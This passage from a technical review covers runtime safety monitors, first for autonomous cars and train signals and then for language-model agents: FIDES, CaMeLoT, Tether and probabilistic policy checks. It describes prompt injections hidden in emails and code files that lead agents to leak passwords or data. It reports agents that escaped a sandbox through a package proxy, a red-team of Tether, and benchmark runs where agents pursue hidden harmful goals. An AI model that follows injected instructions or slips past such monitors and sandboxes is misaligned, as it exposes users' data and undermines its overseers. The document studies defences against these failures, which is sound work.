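This result weakens the argument against conventional monitors. The LiDAR produces a scan every 50 milliseconds, so a monitor has time to read the whole scan itself, discard everything closer than D, and check that the remaining readings leave no large gaps. It would need only a few more lines of code and would tolerate light snow just as well, because it would not have to decide whether a discarded reading came from a snowflake. Richmond's controller discards every close reading too, so its snow filter hardly affects the certificate. For LiDAR, then, the three properties seem compatible in a conventional monitor because of the geometric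 check rather than the certificate. Jackson and colleagues say that their checks are not especially novel and that their contribution is how they organise them. Certificates should help more where the evidence is hard to find, as with lane lines in a camera image.

### What the sensors must get right

A signature proves where a reading came from. The car did not use signatures, but Richmond simulated them. Signing and verifying 100 readings took 1.4 milliseconds with a hash and a secret key shared by the sensor and the monitor. It took 506 milliseconds with RSA, a standard public-key method, which is far too slow for this use. The sensor also signs a timestamp so that the controller can't reuse old readings of an empty road.

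A genuine reading can still be misleading. A mirror across the road could deflect the beam to a distant wall, and the sensor would sign the resulting long distance. Richmond's threat model excludes such physical attacks, and Bansal and colleagues also exclude LiDAR spoofing.

Certificates handle missing readings better than the Illinois detector does. If fog or a black surface keeps the beam from returning, the controller has no distant reading to put in the certificate, so the car brakes. *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars* (Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up from the same group, makes it a principle that only the presence of readings, never their absence, may count as evidence.

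That principle is hard to follow on an open road. Suppose a LiDAR is mounted 2 m above a level road and has a range of 100 m. A beam that passes 1 m above the road at 60 m would reach the ground only at 120 m, so it returns nothing, and the car would have to brake even though the road is empty. Guajardo and colleagues therefore represent beams into the sky or beyond the sensor's range as readings at infinite distance. But unless the sensor can distinguish open space from a surface that absorbs the beam, a missing echo then counts as evidence that the way is clear.

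Their certificate also covers moving objects. The controller groups the readings into objects, each with a velocity, and the monitor makes five checks:

- The readings in each object are close together.
- They move at compatible speeds.
- No part of the scene is left without readings.
- Everything labelled as ground is at ground level.
- No object is within the stopping distance, given its speed and the car's.

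In a simulation based on the Tempe crash, the last check failed and the monitor would have braked, even though the controller had correctly identified the bicycle as an object. Perception Simplex would probably not have braked. The checks do not account for sensor noise, and they can fail for a surface nearly edge-on to the sensor, because neighbouring readings on it are far apart.

### Thin poles, paper bags and needless braking

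A passing LiDAR certificate rules out only obstacles wide and tall enough to contain a rectangle of the required size. A thin pole can stand between readings, and a slanted pole can be long and still not contain such a rectangle. According to Richmond, the hardest shape to detect is a staircase whose steps don't line up with the LiDAR's rows.

Jackson and colleagues reply that such gaps limit what the monitor guarantees, but not how far anyone can rely on the guarantee. They add that if a designer has a better way to detect obstacles, the argument for it should translate into a certificate, and if it doesn't, that casts doubt on the method. This is reasonable for methods based on geometry, but less convincing for a network that recognises a branch by its appearance, which may be right nearly every time without anyone being able to explain why.

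The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so it brakes for both. Richmond suggests comparing several scans, because only a bag flutters. The monitor keeps no history so that it stays simple, but the controller could include evidence from several scans in the certificate.

With a certificate design, a bug in the controller may produce a bad certificate and make the car brake on a clear road. Jackson and colleagues think it is sensible to stop a car whose software has failed, but they admit that this is a problem when stopping is risky. They suggest accepting a gap in the readings if it does not persist from one scan to the next. That would avoid some needless braking but delay the response to a real obstacle.

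### Lane lines

For lane-keeping, the certificate contains a camera image, a curve for each lane boundary as seen from above, and a matrix that converts the overhead view into the camera's. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet on an American freeway. It then projects the curves onto the image and uses standard filters to check that they line up with bright lines or edges.

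The group tried this on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that finds lanes with a neural network. The monitor caught several wrong lane lines, but openpilot corrected them all within a few seconds anyway. The monitor also rejected certificates when other cars hid the lane lines or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which is too slow for a production car. The version for the model car had 325 lines of code, including library calls, and the group had not verified it.

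Camera evidence is weaker than LiDAR evidence because a bright line in an image may not be paint. In one video, a Tesla on Autopilot nearly hit a concrete barrier, presumably because its software mistook sunlight reflected along the barrier for a lane line. The group therefore added LiDAR readings from the supposed lane lines, which the monitor uses to check that the lines are on the ground. When they raised one of two strips of tape above the floor, the monitor rejected the certificate.

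But the monitor gets the position of the ground from the controller, which puts the controller's ground-finding algorithm back in the TCB. Richmond designed another certificate to prove where the ground is, using the LiDAR's lowest row and a dense, flat patch of readings elsewhere. Checking it took about a millisecond, but producing it sometimes took more than 20 seconds. The method also assumes flat ground, and a slanted billboard on a truck could fool it, though probably not for long.

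### Railway signals

*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) applies the idea to trains in shunting yards. The signals there show two semicircles, whose angle distinguishes "stop" from "proceed". A neural network finds a signal in the image, and the monitor searches that part of the image for two shapes of similar size at the expected angle. On 28,283 generated images, three versions of the network each made between 3,545 and 5,944 false detections, and the monitor let through at most 3 from any version. It also rejected some correct detections, so the share of signals found by the smallest network fell from 58 to 50 percent. The monitor relies on OpenCV, a large image-processing library, and had not yet been verified.

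Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, then put the network and monitor in a simulated yard. Some of their set-ups also had a safety shield, which knows where the signals are and stops the train if the network does not detect one where it should. They ran each set-up 500 times:

| Set-up | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (units) |
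|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 100% | 6.4 |
| Network and monitor | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Network and shield | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Network and shield, monitor for "proceed" signals only | 80.4% | 247.0 |
| Network, shield and monitor for all signals | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The network alone was safe only because it kept detecting stop signals that weren't there, so the train hardly moved. Adding the monitor to the shield made the train less safe, even though the monitor rejected every false detection. Gruteser and colleagues traced many of the failures to signals that changed from "proceed" to "stop". The network detected the change, but the monitor rejected the detection. Because the train had already detected a signal there, the shield no longer applied, and the train ran past the stop signal.

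The car's monitor requires evidence before the car may drive on, so the car brakes if a certificate is rejected. The train's monitor also required evidence before the train would stop. Exempting stop signals from the check removed most of the harm, but the result was still no better than with the shield alone.

### Networks that can offer no evidence

Some driving systems use a single network, trained end to end, to connect the sensors to the steering and brakes. Such a network may produce no list of obstacles or lane lines to put in a certificate, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a fundamental limit. They argue that designers should be able to explain why their system works, and that these networks behave unpredictably in situations their training data did not cover. This may not persuade manufacturers if the networks drive better than explainable systems.

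Any program can produce the LiDAR certificate by selecting distant readings that show the road ahead is clear, regardless of which network chose to drive on. Lane-keeping is harder to certify, because a separate lane-finding program might locate the lane in a different place than the network does, and the monitor could not determine which was right.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of runtime checks for robots, also treats the planner as a black box. In its example, a warehouse robot's planner proposes a speed, and a stopping-distance rule with an error margin, much like the one Hunt and colleagues used, determines whether the robot may use that speed. The check relies on the estimated distance and its stated uncertainty, so the software that produces them is back in the TCB.

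## Language-model agents behind information-flow checks

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out with tools, such as functions that read email, edit files or send messages. Agents are easier to guard than cars in that every action passes through software that can record which data went where, so the guard needs no camera. But they work by reading text that strangers wrote, which makes them harder to guard in another way.

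### Why designers treat the model as untrusted

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to forward the mailbox to an outsider. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in data that a model reads. The model receives the request and the emails as one stream of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The markers that separate the request from the emails are also tokens, so an attacker can imitate them.

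Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training cannot make a language model fully reliable at separating commands from data. A processor decides whether a memory page holds code by checking the page's permissions, not its bytes. A language model has only the text itself, so an attacker can in principle write text that defeats any rule the model has learned. Bhattarai and Vu's theorem shows only that such an attack has a nonzero probability of success. The same is true of guessing an encryption key, but cryptographers can bound that probability under stated assumptions. Nobody has a comparable bound for a language model facing an attacker who keeps rewriting the message.

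*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats a program, assuming it may attempt anything and enforcing the rules outside it. Anderson's reference monitor was also meant to enforce rules from outside the program. Bhattarai and Vu call the result authorization security, meaning that forbidden actions do not run, whatever the model outputs. They distinguish it from overall safety because an agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful email.

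The rules also have to cover every route by which data can leave. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks, including one on a coding assistant that asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data out. Its developers had exempted a simple network test from approval, so an instruction hidden in a code file could make the assistant leak passwords through it.

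### Labels and the check before each tool call

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, attaches an information-flow label to every piece of data. One part of the label records whether the source is trusted, and the other who may read the data. When an agent combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it. For a trusted document that A, B and C may read and an untrusted email that B, C and D may read, the combined label is

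(trusted, {A, B, C}) ⊔ (untrusted, {B, C, D}) = (untrusted, {B, C}).

Nobody can reliably determine which parts of its input influenced a model's answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of everything in the model's context. Before each tool call, a deterministic program can then check two rules:

- An action with consequences may run only if the request for it came from a trusted context.
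- Data may leave only if everyone who will receive it is among its permitted readers.

In the email example, the stranger's message makes the context untrusted, so the call that sends email fails the first rule. The program doesn't have to detect the attack or determine whether it influenced the model.

The same rule also blocks the honest summary. FIDES avoids this by keeping restricted data out of the context. When a tool returns untrusted data, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can still pass to another tool. If the user asks it to send the top three emails to a colleague, the model chooses both the fetch call and the send call from the user's request alone, without reading the emails.

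Summarizing untrusted text requires a model to process it. FIDES uses a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only data, and stores its output in another variable. This isn't enough when the next step depends on the content, as in "if someone asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar". The main model can then send the quarantined model a question whose answer must take a restricted form, such as yes or no. Software enforces the form by limiting which tokens the quarantined model can output. A yes or no can't contain hidden instructions, so a policy may let the main model act on it.

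The email's sender still controls that "yes" answer, and the meeting details come from the same email. Twenty yes-or-no answers together can also select among about a million outcomes, yet the label for two combined answers is still "yes or no".

Costa and colleagues prove a confidentiality guarantee called explicit secrecy. For any fixed sequence of steps the agent performs, let g be the sequence's effect on stored data. If two starting states d₁ and d₂ agree on everything public, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must too, so the steps copy nothing secret into a public place. Because the definition holds the sequence fixed, it doesn't rule out leaks through the agent's choice of steps. For example, if an agent reads a confidential report and then messages either Alice or Carol depending on what it found, anyone who sees which of them got a message learns something about the report. Costa and colleagues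 accept this leak because preventing it would mean forbidding nearly every public action after the agent has read a secret.

### FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attack goals. Costa and colleagues combined each task with every attack goal in its setting, using GPT-4o as the model. The table gives the number of successful attacks, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

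| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The zeros come from the rules, since even the basic agent scores zero under them. FIDES completes more tasks under the same rules, on average 8 percentage points more than the basic agent with checks, and 16 points more when both use the stronger model o1. Many of the remaining failures are deliberate. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent.

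The zeros also depend on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the test shows that the enforcement works but not that an administrator would have marked the right fields in advance. They also corrected AgentDojo's automatic count of successful attacks by hand, leaving out attacks that the checks had blocked and actions that the policy allowed. They excluded attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything, although these could still harm someone who relied on the altered text.

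### Checking a plan before it runs

FIDES finds out about a forbidden call when the agent attempts it, perhaps after an hour of work. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole plan first. Their program extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design in which a privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before it can see any untrusted text. Here is a plan of this kind:

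```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Extract Bob's email from: {messages}", EmailAddress)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The second step calls the quarantined model. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite-state model with a state for each step, a branch for each condition, and loops that may stop or continue after every pass. It tracks where each value comes from and marks anything from the quarantined model as tainted. A model checker called nuXmv then tests the plan against rules in temporal logic, such as

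AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted),

where AG means "at every point on every path". This plan breaks the rule at its last step. The model checker returns the offending path, CaMeLoT turns it into feedback, and the privileged model tries to write a better plan, perhaps one that takes the address from the user's own request. All this happens before any tool runs.

A checker that sees the full plan can also enforce rules about what the agent must do later. For example, an agent that handles security alerts might be required to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. A guard that looks at one call at a time cannot enforce this rule, because the agent could still do so later. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven plans, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. This gap is expected, because they had chosen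 rules that CaMeL was not built to express.

CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. The other six depend on facts that nobody knows in advance, such as who can read a file when the agent shares it, so CaMeL's checks still run during execution. On AgentDojo, the two systems agreed in 59 of 75 cases, not counting 22 tasks where the plan failed to do what the user wanted.

One of the seven rules is weaker than its description, "human approval before strong action". Its formula requires only that the plan has *requested* approval. In the plan that Nikolaou and colleagues use as their safe example, the agent requests approval and, on the next line, cuts a computer off from the network without checking the reply. The computer is therefore disconnected even if the human refuses, unless the approval tool itself halts the plan.

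### The wrong Bob

CaMeLoT's rule rejects every address that the quarantined model extracts. FIDES allows some of them, because it gives the quarantined model's output the same label as its input. Suppose a company marks its staff channel as trusted and lets all employees read notes about meetings. Two employees are named Bob, and the quarantined model extracts the wrong Bob's address. The address is well-formed and labeled trusted, and this Bob is a permitted reader, so the message passes both the trust check and the reader check even though it is going to the wrong person.

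A label records where a value came from and who may read it, but not whether the value is correct. An attacker can exploit this. Costa and colleagues mention an email containing instructions for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The policy permits the flow, so the manager receives a blank message. A stricter policy could also require the text of the message to be trusted, but then the agent could never send anyone a summary of an outsider's email.

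In the conditional guarantee for these agents, the safety property S is that no forbidden flow occurs, and the assumption A covers the labels, the policy and the enforcement software. A doesn't include the quarantined model's accuracy, so the guarantee holds even if the model is always wrong. This is a much better guarantee than a car can get from its perception network. But it doesn't ensure that the message reaches the Bob the user meant, which is a separate property that fails whenever the model picks the wrong Bob. The agent could show the user the address before sending, though people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading.

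### Tether: run the command first, then decide

FIDES and CaMeLoT both need a description of what each tool does. That is reasonable for a function such as `send_direct_message`, but coding agents type commands into a terminal, and a single command can start a script that reads many files and contacts a server. Google DeepMind's *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a sandbox and releases its effects only after checking them.

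Inside the sandbox, the command can read the real files, but its changes go into a temporary layer. A component called Isolate records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, write to it or use the network. A proxy holds each outgoing network request until the policy engine has checked everything the command has done so far. If the engine allows all the actions, Tether applies the file changes to the real system. Otherwise, it discards them.

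Isolate translates thousands of system calls into 11 kinds of abstract action. When a process writes to a file, the action is a "write" if the process has read no other file, a "copy" if it has read one, and a "concatenate" if it has read several. This rule is deliberately pessimistic. A script that reads one file and then writes something unrelated to another still counts as having copied the first, which can cause a false alarm but not a missed leak.

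The policy engine keeps a label σ for each file and network host, a label 𝒯 for everything the model has read so far, and the agent's privilege level. The actions update them as follows, leaving out some details about folders and file properties:

| Abstract action | Update |
|---|---|
| Read; receive from network | 𝒯 becomes 𝒯 ⊔ σ(source) |
| Write | σ(file) becomes σ(file) ⊔ 𝒯 |
| Create | σ(new file) becomes 𝒯 |
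| Delete | σ(file) returns to the lowest label |
| Copy; download to a file | σ(target) becomes σ(source) |
| Concatenate | σ(target) becomes the combined label of all sources |
| Send to network; upload a file | None |
| Escalate privilege | The privilege level changes |

Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with a file of company inventory, `data/servers.csv`, which the user has labelled Sensitive. The agent may read it and may upload harmless status reports to an outside site. In its simplest form, the rule allows an upload only if the file's label is Public. The agent then issues three commands:

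| Command | Label of `report.txt` before | Decision | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, so no list of permitted commands could allow one and block the other. The agent can't get around the check by using a temporary file, because each copy keeps the label of the original. The agent can still copy a public template to another file and upload the copy.

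The copy leaves 𝒯 unchanged, since the inventory's contents never reached the model. If the agent displays the file on its screen instead, 𝒯 becomes Sensitive. The fuller policy that Sistla and colleagues used in their tests then blocks the agent from uploading any file to outside sites, even the template, because the model might have typed the secret into it.

Amazon's policy engine Dogwood keeps a log of past actions instead of labels, so its rules have to describe each chain of copies that could move a secret. With m kinds of copying action and chains of up to k copies, that takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns, while Tether needs one rule. For three kinds and up to four copies the total is 120, and a chain of five copies matches none of them. A catch-all rule would be shorter, but it would also block the harmless template.

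### What Lean proves, and what stays trusted

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, so the proofs are about the same definitions that run. They proved some properties of all policies, for instance that adding a permissive rule can never cancel another rule's refusal and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged.

They also proved that seven properties of their 24-rule test policy hold for any sequence of permitted actions, however long. One is that data labelled Secret never enters the model's context if none was there at the start. Another is that an agent cannot gain administrator rights after seeing sensitive or untrusted data. A language model searches for such proofs, and Lean's small proof kernel checks them.

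All these theorems are about abstract actions. If Isolate overlooks a way in which a program moved data, the labels are too low, and the theorem is true of a history that didn't happen. Tether's trusted computing base, as Sistla and colleagues list it, is therefore much larger than the policy engine:

- the operating system's kernel;
- the system-call tracer;
- the driver for the temporary file layer;
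- the network proxy;
- the inference of abstract actions;
- Lean's proof kernel, compiler and runtime.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* would add the policy and the labels to the trusted core. The kernel here is Linux, whose tens of millions of lines of code are far too many for a proof like seL4's. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks on the kernel or escapes from the sandbox.

Isolate itself has not been proved correct. Sistla and colleagues tested it by generating random chains of file operations, running them through many mechanisms, and comparing the inferred labels with the correct ones. They also told a language model to get round Tether in ten tasks, and fixed the gaps it found. One early version had missed hard links, which give a file a second name. The attacks' success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions. Each gap had a definite cause that the developers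 could remove for good, unlike a language model's lapses in judgement. Nobody knows how many gaps are left.

This mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The sandboxes blocked direct internet connections, but the agents could reach a shared service for downloading software packages, and that service could make requests on their behalf. Anderson had found the same kind of gap in GCOS III. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that these sandboxes failed to check every route, in reply to those who conclude that no sandbox can hold a capable model. The reply is fair, but checking every route is harder when the boundary contains large, general-purpose software, as Tether's does.

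### All in-scope attacks blocked

The evaluation replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, and LinuxArena, which covers software engineering on simulated live services. In some runs the agent only did its task, and in others it also pursued a harmful goal. For comparison, Sistla and colleagues ran Auto Mode, the language-model monitor in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, with and without Tether's policy in its instructions:

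| Monitor | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | False alarms | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode | 173 of 199 | 35.3% | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

Tether was the only one to block everything, but on LinuxArena the language model with the policy raised fewer false alarms. Most of Tether's 74 false alarms were arguably correct, because the agent had changed a protected file (50 cases) or contacted an outside server (7 cases) when the task didn't call for it. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every file, which opens secret files even if nothing uses their contents.

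These figures cover only runs in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind that Isolate can trace and the engine can model. Tether doesn't model what happens inside databases or background processes, so for now it can only block them outright. Sistla and colleagues report that this affects 36.3 percent of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5 percent in LinuxArena. In another 28.2 and 22.1 percent, respectively, spotting the harm requires understanding the content, which no monitor of this kind can do. Tether also decrypts secure web traffic only for the simulated servers in the tests, so real use would require a proxy that decrypts all of it.

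A language model drafted the policy, and the team refined it over several rounds by trying it on benchmark runs, so the false-alarm rates are probably a little too low. Even at these rates, most alarms in practice would be false, because attacks are rare. If one run in 10,000 contained an attack, a false-alarm rate of 4.7 percent would produce about 470 false alarms for each attack.

### Rules that depend on meaning

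An agent can put malicious code into a file it has permission to edit without breaking any flow rule. Sistla and colleagues include this among the attacks that no formal monitor can catch. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that people also want rules like "do not share sensitive data" or "do not take harmful actions", where what counts as sensitive or harmful depends on context that formal policy languages can't express.

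Bhattarai and Vu say the objection they take most seriously is that good rules may be impossibly hard to design. They reply that the deterministic layer only has to enforce rules people have chosen, not decide what is safe, and that those rules can be cautious, with explicit, logged exceptions. They add that the difficulty counts even more against learned defences, and that a 5 percent attack success rate is not reassuring when a single success can expose a password.

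This is convincing when a rule names a file, a server or a tool. Somebody marked `servers.csv` as sensitive, and Tether could then track that label through any number of copies without interpreting the file's contents. But a company with millions of documents can't label them all by hand. If it uses a classifier to assign the labels, the guarantee again depends on a neural network, and a secret that the classifier marks Public can be uploaded even though every theorem still holds.

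## A security monitor whose facts come from classifiers

A security monitor can enforce an exact rule, such as "send nothing that contains personal data", even when a classifier labels the documents. But the classifier only estimates whether a document contains personal data, usually as a probability. Ordinary monitors round that probability to yes or no. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026), from a project led from Google DeepMind, describes a monitor that keeps the probability and carries it through everything the agent does with the document. The monitor computes the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with the classifiers' estimates, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit.

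### Two doubtful messages

The method builds on FORGE, a monitor that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe. FORGE records an agent's messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an arrow wherever one may have influenced another. Before each action, it checks rules in Datalog, a database query language in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

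```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

This rule blocks any action that sends data outside, depends on untrusted input and carries a secret. On AgentDojo, adding such rules to an agent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1 to 0.9 percent. It also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 83.7 to 62.5 percent. The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts "faithfully describe" what happened. Policy authors may use classifiers to supply some of those facts.

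Suppose a rule forbids an agent from sending an outside service anything that depends on a message about XYZ Corp. One message contains unreleased revenue figures for "Project Horizon", and the next is a request to turn "these numbers" into a press release. A classifier estimates that the first message concerns XYZ Corp with probability 0.45 and the second with probability 0.25. A monitor that applies a 0.5 threshold to each probability treats neither message as being about XYZ Corp, so it lets the agent send the text.

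The rule, however, depends on the probability that *at least one* message concerns XYZ Corp. If the two are independent, that is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59. If nothing is known about how they are related, we have only

P(either) = P(first) + P(second) − P(both),

where P(both) can be anything from 0 to 0.25. The answer therefore lies between 0.45 and 0.70. A monitor that must never understate the risk has to use 0.70, so with a limit of 0.5 it blocks the action.

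Solko-Breslin and colleagues call this the correct decision, but it may not be. "These numbers" refers to the first message, so probably either both messages concern XYZ Corp or neither does. That would put the risk close to 0.45, which is within the limit. The worst-case bound prevents the monitor from underestimating the risk, but it also blocks some actions the company would have accepted.

### From a chain of commands to one number

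The same calculation works for a series of tool calls. An agent has to remove sensitive data from one file, combine the result with another file, and send everything to a vendor. It uses four commands:

1. Redact `a.txt` and save the result as `i1.txt`.
2. Join `b.txt` and `i1.txt` to make `i2.txt`.
3. Copy `i2.txt` to `res.txt`.
4. Send `res.txt` to the vendor.

A classifier gives `a.txt` a 0.9 probability of being sensitive and `b.txt` a 0.2 probability. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. As in Tether, each command has a fixed rule for passing labels on. The file `i1.txt` is sensitive if `a.txt` is sensitive *and* the redaction fails. The file `i2.txt` is sensitive if `i1.txt` *or* `b.txt` is. The file `res.txt` is a copy of `i2.txt`.

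Three uncertain facts give eight possible worlds, and the rules determine whether `res.txt` is sensitive in each. The exact method treats the probabilities of these eight worlds as unknowns and uses linear programming to find the values that make a leak most likely. The values must be nonnegative, add up to 1, and agree with the 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 already given.

The worst-case probability is 0.30. This occurs if the redaction tool fails only when `a.txt` is sensitive, which contributes 0.1, and `b.txt` is sensitive only when the tool works, which adds 0.2. Assuming independence gives 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018, or 0.272. A company that blocks everything at 0.30 or above would stop the file if it used the worst-case figure but send it if it assumed independence.

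Assuming that failures are independent can produce a much larger error. If the agent runs a redaction tool with a 10 percent failure rate twice on the same file, multiplying the rates gives a 1 percent chance that both runs fail. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the real chance may still be 10 percent.

The exact method soon becomes too slow, because *n* uncertain facts have 2ⁿ combinations. With 40 facts, there are over a trillion. The faster method keeps only the probability of each fact and the probability that each pair of facts is true together, which for 40 facts is 820 numbers. That is enough to express the rules, because the researchers can split any rule into steps that combine at most two facts. For example,

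P(i2) = P(i1) + P(b) − P(i1 and b).

The method then searches for the numbers that give the highest risk while obeying the rules and forming a positive semidefinite matrix. The matrix condition means that the average square of any weighted sum of the facts, calculated from these numbers, is never negative. This search is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers handle in polynomial time.

The result can never be lower than the exact worst case, because the search covers the numbers produced by every real probability distribution. It may overstate the risk, because it also covers some sets of numbers that no distribution could produce. For the two messages, the published conditions allow P(both) to be about −0.10, which raises the bound from 0.70 to 0.80. Requiring P(both) to be at least zero brings the bound back to 0.70. The bounds in the experiments were tight enough to suggest that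 the actual program includes a requirement like this.

### Tests with invented probabilities

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands from the Intercode-NL2Bash benchmark, adding a final step to each that sends the output to someone else. They also used 377 agent runs from ATBench, many of which already included such a step. They generated the classifiers' probabilities and the redaction tool's failure rates at random. Because they needed the exact answer for comparison, they left out tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules in total.

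An action counted as a violation if its exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit. The table gives the share of violations that each method blocked. "Separate thresholds" means a deterministic monitor that rounds each fact to true or false, using the best of nine thresholds.

| Benchmark | Risk limit | Separate thresholds | Independence assumed | Semidefinite bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercode | 0.2 | 71.6% | 60.0% | 100% |
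| Intercode | 0.5 | 70.2% | 70.2% | 100% |
| Intercode | 0.8 | 93.9% | 63.6% | 100% |
| ATBench | 0.2 | 83.5% | 88.4% | 100% |
| ATBench | 0.5 | 95.0% | 91.9% | 100% |
| ATBench | 0.8 | 96.5% | 78.7% | 100% |

The last column follows from the theorem: because the bound is never below the exact risk, the method can't miss a case where the exact risk is over the limit. The more informative result is that the method rarely blocked an action unnecessarily. In five of the six rows, every action it blocked was a violation, and in the other row 98.3 percent were. For the deterministic monitor, the share of blocked actions that were violations ranged from 94.9 to 100 percent.

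The method took 0.2 seconds on average for Intercode and 0.3 for ATBench. Praline, an earlier program that also gives worst-case bounds, took 1.0 and 7.2 seconds. On six analyses of how cryptographic software leaks secrets, neither program made a mistake, but Praline was faster, taking 0.3 seconds compared with 1.9.

The agent tests did not use a real classifier, so the figures do not show how many secrets would leak in practice. The limits are also loose. Even the strictest allows an action with a one-in-five chance of leaking something, which would be far too risky for a password.

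Information about correlations can tighten the bound. For the two messages, knowing that they are positively correlated lowers it from 0.70 to 0.59. When the researchers specified that all the input files in Intercode tended to be sensitive together, the independence method blocked too much. With a limit of 0.2, only 60.6 percent of the actions it blocked were violations, compared with 98.2 percent for the semidefinite method. But somebody has to supply the information about correlations, such as a user who says that the files in a folder contain similar data. If the user is wrong, the bound may be too low.

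### A thousand calls

The redaction tool's failure rate also has to come from somewhere. Solko-Breslin and colleagues propose testing each tool on examples with known answers and calculating a Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard upper limit on an error rate. If a detector makes no errors in N trials, the 95 percent bound is the rate u at which a perfect result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − u)ᴺ = 0.05.

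For N = 3,000, u is about 0.1 percent. That looks like an excellent detector. Now suppose an agent calls it 1,000 times in one run, and the true error rate is as high as this bound allows:

| How the errors are related | Chance of at least one error in the run |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 calls fail together or none does | 0.1% |
| Errors are independent | 63% |
| No run contains more than one error | 99.8% |

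All three are compatible with the test. A monitor that assumes nothing about correlation must use the last, 99.8 percent, which is nearly useless as a bound. Solko-Breslin and colleagues call this the main limitation of their approach. When a long run merges many uncertain facts, the bound can climb to 1 even if each fact is very unlikely. For example, merging five files that each have a 0.2 probability of being sensitive raises the bound to 1.

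Only errors that can affect what the agent sends count towards the bound, so a mistake about a file that stays on the computer doesn't count. But if all 1,000 calls matter, reducing the bound to 1 percent takes about 300,000 error-free trials. Engineers could instead test whole runs, which would account for any correlation within a run, but they would need about 300 error-free runs, or 300,000 calls again.

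Real errors probably fall somewhere between the extremes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual example of an agent that has a 99 percent chance of getting each step right but less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. This assumes that errors are independent, and the paper also cites evidence against that assumption. A coding agent based on GPT-4 eventually succeeded with 90.5 percent of its edits, but with only 57.2 percent after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference. If a detector's errors cluster in the same way, fewer runs will contain any error, which helps when a single leak is enough to do the damage. But a tendency observed in one agent can't justify a lower bound for another.

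Each bound holds with 95 percent confidence, so if a monitor relies on ten of them, the chance that all ten hold could be as low as 50 percent. Engineers can fix this by requiring 99.5 percent confidence for each, which takes about 5,300 error-free trials per detector instead of 3,000. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent samples of what the detector will face in use, even though the method was designed to avoid assuming independence during the run.

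### Attackers who choose the input

The attacker in this threat model can steer the agent and knows the tools, the policy and the detectors' failure rates, but can't change those rates. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest two possible justifications for this last assumption, but test neither. The detectors might read only material that an attacker can't influence, or their training might have made them robust to the changes an attacker could make.

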